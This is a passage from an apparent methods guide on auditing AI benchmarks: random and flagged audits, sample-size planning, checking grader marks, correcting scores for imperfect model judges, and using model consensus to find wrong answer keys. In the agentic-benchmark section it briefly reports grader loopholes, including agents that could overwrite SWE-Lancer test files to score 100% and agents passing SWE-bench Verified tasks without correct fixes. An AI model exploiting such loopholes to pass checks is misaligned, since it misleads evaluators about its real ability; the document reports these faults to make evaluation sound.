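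The Korean speech benchmarks had a more balanced audit. Kim and colleagues sampled 360 of the 12,345 released items, and two people who had not helped build the benchmarks judged each one independently. An item passed only if both thought it contained enough evidence to determine the intended answer. Of the 353 items with two complete judgements, 91.2% passed. Counting the other seven as failures would lower the figure only to 89.4%.

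| Benchmark | Released items | Items with two judgements | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVoiceBench | 7,306 | 178 | 92.1% |
| KOpenAudioBench | 2,835 | 57 | 86.0% |
| KMMAU | 2,204 | 118 | 92.4% |

The audit took equal numbers of items from each part of a benchmark, regardless of its size, so the 91.2% is not a weighted estimate. Weighting the three benchmarks by their released items gives 90.8%. The difference is small because the three pass rates are similar, which the team could not have known without measuring them separately. The audit also sampled only three of KOpenAudioBench's four parts, a gap much like the missing law items.

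Kim and colleagues call their pass rates lower bounds because they count every disagreement between the two judges as a failure. The rule is sensibly strict, but it doesn't protect against an unlucky sample or a fault that both judges missed. For instance, all 29 sampled KMMAU questions that a program had generated from speaker information passed. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of such questions, or around 65 of the 646, could still be bad.

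Splitting the results further soon leaves too few items in each group for a reliable error rate. Among KMMAU questions generated from transcripts, all 15 about word order passed, but only 12 of the 15 about word frequency did. If three bad items were distributed at random among these 30, all three would be in the word-frequency group 11% of the time. This hints at a problem with word-frequency questions, but checking more of them would be wiser than publishing a 20% error rate. A good rule is to audit by the categories that get their own published scores, and to treat differences between smaller groups as a reason to check more items.

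### Flagged audits

A flagged audit covers only the items that an algorithm or model marked as suspicious. This is usually the quickest way to find errors, but it gives only a minimum for the error rate of the whole benchmark, as with ImageNet.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 questions that models answer by writing database queries. An AI review flagged 73 questions whose reference query (the answer key) looked wrong. Two database experts judged these questions mixed with a comparison group of unflagged ones, without knowing which were which. They found 54.8% of the flagged questions and 20% of the comparison group defective.

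Someone who counted only the 40 confirmed flags would report an error rate of 7.9%. Someone who applied the 54.8% to the whole set would report a rate about seven times higher. Weighting each group by its size, Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions are defective (12.2% to 22.8%), or about 89. The flags therefore caught fewer than half of the bad keys. (The estimate can be below 20% because the comparison group apparently came from questions on which an automatic test had rejected a model's answer, and those are likelier than others to have a faulty key.)

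Flags work much better for choosing which labels to repair. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes e-commerce data labeled with the help of several language models. The models disagreed on 11.1% of the items, and 66.8% of the labels on those items were wrong, compared with an estimated 2.37% where the models agreed. Having an expert review only the disagreements cut the estimated error rate from 9.5% to 2.1%. For every 1,000 items, the expert would check 111 and remove about 74 errors, while checking 111 random items would remove about 11.

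The team could estimate the 2.1% because it also audited 400 items on which the models had agreed. The audit found 12 errors among 300 items with mixed support and none among the 100 items with unanimous support. The published interval for the remaining error rate is 1.0% to 3.3%, but it reflects only the uncertainty in the 12 out of 300 and assumes the unanimous items have no errors. Finding no errors in 100 items is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and unanimous items are about 36% of the whole set, so they could add another percentage point. The estimate also assumes that the one expert who settled the disagreements was always right.

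The best design usually combines the two methods. The team checks every flagged item and repairs what it finds, then checks a random sample of the unflagged items and weights the two groups by size. It should report the two checks on separate lines, because "we checked 300 items" could describe either a random sample or a set of flagged items.

### How many items to check in each category

For a category with *N* items, an expected error rate *p* and a desired margin *d*, the approximate number of checks is

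*n*₀ = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

*n* = *n*₀ ÷ (1 + (*n*₀ − 1) ÷ *N*)

The second line reduces the number of checks for small categories, where each check covers a noticeable share of the items. The table shows how many checks are needed for a margin of ±5 percentage points.

| Expected error rate | 200 items | 600 items | 1,200 items | Very many items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54 | 66 | 69 | 73 |
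| 10% | 83 | 113 | 125 | 139 |
| 20% | 111 | 175 | 205 | 246 |
| 50% | 132 | 235 | 292 | 385 |

The number of checks needed grows much more slowly than the size of the category. At an expected error rate of 10%, a category of 200 items needs 42% coverage for this margin, but one of 1,200 needs only 10%. Low coverage therefore isn't necessarily a bad sign in a large benchmark. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which used AI to label research papers, had a person check 1,000 of its 19,405 records without seeing the AI's labels. This covered only 5% of the records, but the margin is at most about 3 points. A team that can't estimate the error rate can use the 50% row, which is the most cautious, or check 30 items per category first and plan the rest from the results.

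The team has to divide a fixed number of checks between categories. Proportional allocation gives each category the same share of the checks as it has of the items. Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate by making the number of checks in each category proportional to the category's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its error rate. Larger categories and those with error rates closer to 50% get more checks. The next table shows different ways to divide the team's 660 checks, assuming that 10% of the law items are faulty.

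| Plan | Checks in maths, biology, law | Overall margin | Biology margin | Law margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the team did | 600, 60, 0 | Unknown | ±10 points | Unknown |
| Proportional | 396, 198, 66 | ±1.6 | ±4.6 | ±5.9 |
| As equal as possible | 230, 230, 200 | ±1.6 | ±4.1 | None, all checked |
| Neyman | 237, 338, 85 | ±1.4 | ±2.8 | ±4.8 |

Any of the last three plans would have been far better than what the team did. The choice between them matters less, though it matters more when categories are very unequal in size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a large multiple-choice test, grouping the answers by how confident the model said it was. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 when allocation was proportional. Neyman allocation reduced the error only to 2.4,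 even though it used error rates that a real team wouldn't know in advance.

Proportional allocation is therefore a good default for an overall figure, but it leaves small categories with few checks, and someone choosing a model for legal work needs the law figure. If a benchmark publishes a score for each subject, the team should first use the sample-size table to set a minimum number of checks per subject, then assign the remaining checks where they most reduce the overall margin of error.

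### After the repairs

When teams fix or remove the faulty items they find, the measured rate no longer describes the benchmark they release. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) are unusually clear about this in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, whose benchmark tests whether models know when to search for more information. Three annotators judged each of 100 items sampled across six task types, and 94 were usable by majority vote (95% interval 87.4% to 97.8%). The team discarded the other six. They warn that 94% describes the pool before removal, and that measuring the released set would take a new sample.

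Removing the bad items found in a check can leave most of the bad items in place. The released set has 429 items, of which the annotators had approved 94 and never seen 335. If about 6% of those 335 are defective, 20 bad items remain, or 4.7% of the released set. In the invented benchmark, fixing all 24 known errors would leave an estimated 12 in maths and 108 in biology. The estimated error rate would fall from between 7.2% and 17.2% to between 6% and 16%. The team could truthfully say it "corrected all errors found" while about five sixths of the estimated errors in maths and biology remained.

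This arithmetic works if the audit was random and the team changed only the items it had checked. But teams often look for similar faults in other items too, and some of their corrections may be wrong. In that case, only a fresh random sample of the released version can show how good it is. *Humanity's Last Exam* took such a sample after its repairs.

### Separate scores for the checked items

Makers can also publish model scores on the human-checked items alone. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 800 claims from peer reviews, which models compare with the paper under review. Language models produced most of the labels, and a person settled disagreements. Two trained annotators then labelled 300 of the claims themselves, so item coverage is 37.5%. The paper reports model scores on these 300 separately.

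This lets a reader test whether bad labels explain the low scores. Five models, each with four methods of finding relevant passages, scored between 23% and 34% on the human-labelled claims. Each of these 20 scores was within about three points of the same system's score on all 800 claims, so label errors are probably not the main reason that models do badly. If scores on the human-labelled claims had been 20 points higher, the full benchmark would have been hard to trust.

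The human labels matched the automatic ones on 90.3% of the 300 claims, with almost the same rate for objective claims (90.5%) and subjective ones (90.1%). These figures can be extended to the other 500 claims only if the 300 are typical, and the description of the subset doesn't mention random selection. The subset does have a similar mix, with 53% objective claims compared with 56% in the full set. The ethics statement contains a small slip, giving the number of human-labelled claims as 150 instead of 300, which would lower the human-labelled share from 37.5% to 19%.

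*Peerify* has two sets of automatic labels for the same 800 claims, one based on the authors' replies to reviewers and the other on the paper itself. The two sets agree on only 175 claims. If both matched the human labels on 90% of the 300 claims people checked, they would agree with each other on at least 240. The 90.3% agreement can therefore apply to only one set, and the mix of labels suggests it is the one based on the authors' replies. Benchmark makers should report which version of the answer key people checked, as well as the number of items.

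### The objection that checking costs too much

The cost of checking a benchmark depends on the precision the team wants, and only weakly on the benchmark's size. This matters for small teams with large benchmarks, because expert time is expensive. If a blind solution takes half an hour at $100 an hour, each check costs $50.

| Plan | Checks | Cost | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 2,000 | $100,000 | The number of detectable errors, and a chance to fix them all |
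| What the team did | 660 | $33,000 | Between 7.2% and 17.2% are faulty, give or take 3 points |
| Planned audit | 421 | $21,050 | The overall rate within 2 points, and a useful figure for each subject |

The planned audit checks 163 maths items, 175 biology items and 83 law items, which is enough for a margin of error of 2 points in maths and 5 in the other subjects if law's error rate is about 10%. It would cost a third less than the checks the team actually ran and let them answer more questions. Having already spent $33,000, the team could still reach the same precision in biology and law by checking 115 more biology items and 83 law items, for another $9,900.

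On a larger scale, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) simulated audits of 30,908 ImageNet records for which corrected labels already existed, and 8.09% of the original labels were wrong. Estimating that rate to within 2 percentage points took a median of 1,394 to 1,539 checks, depending on the method, or about 5% of the records. The methods let auditors look at the results after every check and stop as soon as the margin is small enough. This flexibility requires more checks, since a sample of about 750, fixed in advance, would have given the same margin. However, choosing that sample size in advance requires a good guess at the error rate.

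The objection is stronger when each item is very expensive to check. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimated cost of about $2 million, or $3,900 a document, for CUAD, a set of 510 legal documents labelled by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys. If a fresh check cost as much as the original labelling, checking 30 random documents would cost about $118,000, and finding no errors would show only that the error rate is probably below 10%. A team may have to accept a wide margin of error for a benchmark like this, but it can still publish the number of documents it checked and the resulting interval at almost no cost.

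Replacing people with a language model doesn't always save money either. A judge model makes mistakes, so people must first label enough examples to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Choi and colleagues compared using a judge with having people check a random sample of answers directly. In the calculation most favourable to the judges, which ignores the cost of running them, only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge required fewer human labels on a text benchmark, and none did on a benchmark with images. Using one judge that was right 84% of the time would have required four times as many human labels as a direct check, because it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

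## Checking the marks given to answers

Even a perfect audit of a benchmark's items can't find mistakes in marking. One item in Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, asks for the height of a cone-shaped flask. The reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6. A model answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number, but the benchmark's automatic grader marked it wrong. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) found the error by comparing that grader's marks with another grader's and having mathematicians review the disagreements.

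### How graders go wrong

Exact matching usually errs by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, like "100 °C" in the boiling-water example. A benchmark maker can loosen the rule to accept any response that contains the key. But if the key is "Paris", the looser rule also accepts "not Paris" and a list of every capital in Europe.

Faults like these are common in agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a task that takes many steps, such as changing a customer's flight. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned known faults into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven of them, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had done the task. The table lists some of the faults whose effects they measured.

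| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on tasks that are meant to be impossible | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% is possible without doing any task |
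| WebArena | Matching ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The do-nothing agent outscored an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing and would expose this kind of fault before anyone checked a mark by hand, but at least seven of the ten benchmarks reported no result for one.

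For model judges, the checklist calls for evidence that the judge is accurate, marks consistently and agrees with people. The paper's main text criticizes WebArena for using a judge without validating it. This looks too harsh, because the paper's own detailed assessment credits WebArena with measuring the judge's accuracy and names the appendix where it did so. The judge still accepted empty replies, and good average accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't rule out errors on kinds of answers that nobody tested.

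### Test suites and SWE-bench Verified

A coding benchmark uses tests both to define a correct answer and to mark the model's code. Tests can be strict enough to reject correct code or weak enough to accept faulty code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the project's code, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different correct fix may fail.

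OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 for vagueness in the description and for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers had objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to the description in 38.3%. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the hard ones as possible.

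Item coverage was therefore 100%. Three checkers reviewed every item, and any one of them could reject it. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, or 27.6%. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the audited tasks materially flawed.

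| Finding | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so correct solutions that use another name fail immediately. In another, the developers' original change fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all of them, but the description covers only one.

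OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Because this was a flagged audit rather than a random sample, it shows only that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed.

The selection of the 138 tasks also favoured those with overly strict tests, because such tests make models fail. Models tend to pass tasks with weak tests, so the audit would usually have missed them. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without producing a correct fix.

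The 2024 screening missed so much because the developers had to imagine which valid solutions the tests might reject, which is hard to do from reading alone. By the time of the audit, the engineers had 64 real attempts at every task and could see from repeated failures where to look. Checking how a grader marks real answers can reveal faults that people miss when they read the items.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best published score at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's later release notes. Strict tests therefore don't lower every model's score equally, because a model trained on the original fix is more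 likely to pass.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited too. In that audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks broken, 34.1% of the total, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. This time the filter examined the tests and the models' attempts directly, and weak tests turned up more often. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often.

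### Two judges, two rankings

A model judge can match differently written answers that mean the same thing, but only if it is competent enough in the subject. Ballon and colleagues tested this on Omni-MATH. A mathematician first reviewed all the problems twice and edited 647 of them. The team set aside 247 problems unsuited to a grader that compares final answers, such as proofs and problems with images. The other 4,181 form the clean part of the revised benchmark, Omni-MATH-2.

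Five models answered these problems, and two judges marked every answer: Omni-Judge, which the original makers had trained for this purpose, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

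Changing the judge from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini raised Gemini's score by 6.5 points, moving it from third place to first, and left Kimi's score almost unchanged. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi about 4 points higher.

Two mathematicians checked which judge was right on 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers where the judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or its key was faulty. With those excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it did not detect that an answer was equivalent to the key.

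The 96.4% figure applies only to disagreements, and the judges agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers. Together, these figures imply that about 7% of Omni-Judge's marks for GPT-5 were wrong, plus any errors that both judges made. The mathematicians did not audit the marks on which the judges agreed, and those marks can also be wrong. In 28 of the problems that the team had set aside, GPT-5 pointed out that a necessary picture was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

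Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini gave GPT-5 scores only one point apart, a difference of about 44 answers, although they disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge must have failed about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini passed, and passed about 147 that GPT-5 mini failed. These disagreements nearly cancelled out for GPT-5, but not for Gemini. If a grader's average score is close to a person's, that is therefore only weak evidence that its individual marks are right.

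### How a person checks a mark

The checker needs the question, the answer key and the model's full response. For an agent, they also need the test results or the final state of whatever it changed. They should decide on a mark before seeing the grader's, for the same reason that solving a question blind is better than reading the author's solution. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro formed their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis.

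It helps to record separately whether a response matches the answer key and whether it is correct, because the two records together show what needs fixing.

| What the checker finds | Grader's mark | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the key and is right | Wrong | The grader |
| Differs from the key and is wrong | Right | The grader |
| Differs from the key but is right | Wrong | The key |
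| Matches the key but is wrong | Right | The key |

One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers with a certain property. The answer key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, and GPT-5 described them all correctly. GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the key as correct, marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because the four listed pairs belong to the infinite family. A checker who recorded only whether each mark was deserved would blame GPT-5 mini, even though it had followed its instructions.

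Sometimes the answer key is right but the marking rule doesn't suit the question. Some contest problems ask for an estimate and award points for closeness. On one such problem, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.4 points under the contest's rule, but the judge failed it for not matching the exact value.

The marks to be checked should be a random sample of both passes and failures. Developers have a reason to complain when a grader fails their model's correct answer, but nobody is likely to complain about an undeserved pass.

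### Correcting a score for an imperfect judge

Once people have checked a sample of marks, they can estimate how the judge's mistakes affect the score. Two figures describe those mistakes:

Sensitivity = the share of truly right answers that the judge marks right

Specificity = the share of truly wrong answers that the judge marks wrong

Suppose a model gives 1,600 answers, of which 900 are right and 700 wrong. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95, so it passes 855 of the right answers. Its specificity is 0.85, so it also passes 105 of the wrong ones. The observed score is 960 out of 1,600, or 60%, while the true accuracy is 56%. In general,

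Observed = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

True accuracy = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the true accuracy is (0.60 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or 56%. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.85, the same observed score of 60% would mean a true accuracy of 0.55 ÷ 0.90, or 61%.

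Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect judge tends to overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, the judge's errors cancel out when a model's true accuracy is 75%. A model that is right 30% of the time scores 39%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 91%, so a true gap of 65 points shrinks to 52.

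The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If they come from 200 randomly chosen answers, the corrected 56% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, even if the judge has marked very many answers. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten right and ten wrong answers first, then using the results to decide which kind to check more of.

### Every model needs its own checks

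Suppose two models both have an observed score of 60%. The judge's specificity is 0.85 on the first model's answers and 0.95 on the second's, perhaps because the first writes more persuasive wrong answers. Its sensitivity is 0.95 on both. Despite their equal scores, the first model is right 56% of the time and the second 61%.

Checking only the first model's answers would not reveal this and could even reverse the ranking. If the second model's observed score were 59%, its true accuracy would be 60%. Applying the first model's correction to both would put the second model at 55%, one point behind the first, when it is actually about four points ahead.

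The main dispute about reusing checks is whether this happens in practice. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid for a new set of answers if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. If that held across models, one set of human marks would be enough for all of them. Fiedler (2026) tested the assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two judges, two models and two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. The table gives sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

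| Subject and judge | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in maths could be chance, but those in biology are too large. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's biology answers, including the judge from a different family, so family favouritism doesn't explain the gap. In biology, using the same checks for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. With a value as low as 0.09, the formula also multiplies any error in the observed score about tenfold, so no correction helps much.

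Fiedler allows teams to share checks between models once they have shown that a particular judge treats those models alike. But showing this requires checked marks from each model, so most of the saved work has to be done anyway. The biology results also show that a judge can treat two models alike in one subject and very differently in another. Teams therefore need to spread checked marks across models as well as categories.

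### Combining a few human marks with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use a small human sample. It takes the judge's average over a large number of answers and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the answers that people also marked:

Estimate = judge's average on the unchecked answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the checked ones

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's 10,000 unchecked answers. On another 200 answers, chosen at random, people pass 57% and the judge passes 61%. The judge's pass rate is four points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 60% minus four points, or 56%.

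The method avoids a choice described in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), between a hundred human marks, which give an unbiased but imprecise score, and 5,000 automatic marks, which give a precise score that may be wrong. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, intervals that ignored the machine's errors and treated its predictions as true missed the right value.

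For a model that is right 56% of the time and the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.85, 200 human marks give roughly these margins if the judge has marked a very large number of answers:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±6.9 points |
| Correction formula | ±5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 points |

Without the judge, a margin of ±4.2 points would take about 530 human marks. The saving depends on how accurate the judge is. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.70 and the model was right half the time, adding the judge's marks would widen the margin from 6.9 points to 7.6. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method with an adjustable weight on the judge's marks, which can prevent this loss. With the best weight, the margin for the weak judge would be 6.4 points, only slightly narrower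 than the 6.9 from human marks alone. Choi and colleagues likewise found that a judge seldom reduced the number of human labels they needed.

The method also works with stratified samples. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) found in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that stratifying the human marks could make the estimates considerably more precise.

Suppose ten models take a benchmark with three subjects, and experts have time to check 400 marks, or 40 per model. With the better judge above, each model's score would have a margin of about 9 points. Checking 50 marks for every combination of model and subject would reduce the margin to about 5 points, but it would require 1,500 checks, which would take 125 hours at five minutes each. It makes sense to check different models' answers to the same items, because the expert has to understand each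 item only once and the models face the same questions.

### When people disagree about the mark

All these methods assume that people can establish the right mark. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, treating human disagreement as absent or already settled. The assumption is usually reasonable for maths answers but may not be for medical advice.

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, grades responses against lists of criteria, originally using GPT-4.1 as the grader. OpenAI also released 29,511 judgements about whether a response met a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) used these to test a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, and measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and weights "met" and "not met" equally. The grader scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while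 the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

The model thus agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. This is a good reason to think it could stand in for one physician, but it doesn't establish that its marks are right. Agreement of 0.672 is low enough that many criteria could be vague or many labels careless, and a grader could match the physicians' shared habits, including bad ones. To calculate sensitivity and specificity, a team first has to decide what counts as the right mark, such as the majority view of five physicians.

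Two graders that agree with physicians to a similar degree can still give the same model different scores. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's marks for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the scores OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's marks were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on the subset of consensus criteria. Some of the difference may come from how the two teams ran the model. Still, no single adjustment could convert one grader's scores into the other's, so *MeditronFO* compares only models marked by the same grader.

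### Checking every mark

In a small benchmark, people can review every mark instead of a sample. *LONGBANANA* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image-generation set-ups on 90 tasks, each of which asks for one image that combines details from about 32 reference pictures. Every task has a checklist of about 52 points, such as whether the picture contains exactly two handbags. People reviewed all 46,700 marks across the 900 images, so grading coverage is 100%.

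To check the quality of the human marks, the team had two people independently mark 15% of the points (7,005) as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. They gave the same mark 89.4% of the time. A later audit of 5,604 randomly chosen final marks corrected 3.3% of them. Between the first and last rounds of marking, 5.7% of the marks changed. These changes moved the average set-up's score by 1.5 points and the most affected set-up's by 3.1, but the same set-up stayed in first place.

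Cao and colleagues had a human mark for every point, so they could test automatic judges unusually thoroughly. A judge that marked the whole checklist in a single call matched the human marks 51% of the time. A more elaborate judge, which examined each point separately and used tools for tasks such as counting objects, matched them 67% of the time. In a quarter of its marks, it marked a point satisfied when people had marked it unsatisfied, or the reverse.

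Yet the elaborate judge's total scores for the 900 images correlated at 0.87 with the human totals. As with GPT-5's scores on Omni-MATH-2, many errors in individual marks cancel out in a total. The correlation supports using the judge to tell good images from bad ones, but not to identify which requirement an image failed.

Cao and colleagues use the correlation to justify publishing the automatic judge's scores in their main results, although they already had human marks for all the images. So even when people have marked every answer, the published scores may not be based on their marks. A benchmark maker should state which marks went into the scores, and publish both sets of scores if people marked everything.

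Full coverage is also hard to keep up because each new system adds 4,670 marks, which would take about 78 hours at a minute each, before any second review. A team without time to do this for every new system could have people mark a random sample of the system's images and use the existing 46,700 human marks to choose the best available judge for the rest.

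## When AI systems do the checking

A language model can go through a whole benchmark in hours, at a small fraction of what experts cost. Many audits now begin with software that picks out suspect items, and some also use software to decide whether those items are flawed. The software may look for models that agree on an answer other than the one in the answer key, for odd patterns in which models get an item right, or for published evidence against the key.

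### Models that agree against the key

When a dozen good models agree on an answer that differs from the key, either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in a preprint of December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 5,406 MMLU questions through 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the models' answer was right on 61 of those 63. The other six questions remain unresolved.

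One disputed question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook result, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

The annotators in Gema and colleagues' audit of MMLU had already settled 34 of the 63. Yue and Vance found the other 29 among the remaining 35 disputes. EconoTimes refers to the judges only as "researchers" and "experts", and doesn't report their fields or whether they had seen the models' answer before deciding.

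When all 12 models disagreed with an answer key, the key was therefore wrong at least 91% of the time (63 of 69), or 83% on the newly judged questions. But they all disagreed with only 34 (40%) of the 85 keys that the earlier audit had corrected among the 5,406 questions. If that rate holds for all wrong keys, there are about 158 of them (63 / 0.40), or 2.9% of the questions. The real number may be higher, because errors that people notice are probably also easier for models to detect.

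Agreement between fewer models is weaker evidence. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes a test of three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and that option differed from the answer key. The paper calls these questions "candidates" for correction rather than errors, because the models often made the same mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the items to break any link between the models' answers.

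Errors found by model consensus may also matter least for rankings, since every model fails those questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models all missed 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. It also faulted 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, which are the ones that decide close comparisons. No clinician ruled on any of these questions, so both figures are one model's opinion.

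Consensus is difficult to interpret on very hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight candidate answers to each medical question, apparently from the same underlying model. Unanimous answers differed from the answer key 13–22% of the time on three established benchmarks and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. If the key were wrong in all of those cases, about 23% of MedXpertQA's keys would be wrong. That could be true, given what audits found in *Humanity's Last Exam* and FrontierMath, but the model may instead lack the medical knowledge to answer correctly, and consensus alone can't show which explanation is right.

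### Odd patterns of right and wrong answers

Strong models should do better than weak ones on most items, so an item that weak models pass and strong models fail may be flawed. Designers of school exams have long known this idea, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) turned it into a method for AI benchmarks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*.

Suppose 80 models answer two items, A and B, and half the models get each one right.

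| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pair | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 | +0.71 |
| Suspicious pair | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 | −0.71 |

The last column is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a continuous quantity lies behind each right-or-wrong result, and that a model answers correctly when this quantity passes a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two hidden quantities that would produce the observed counts. When half the models get each item right, it has a simple formula:

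Correlation = sin(2π × (share of models with both right − ¼))

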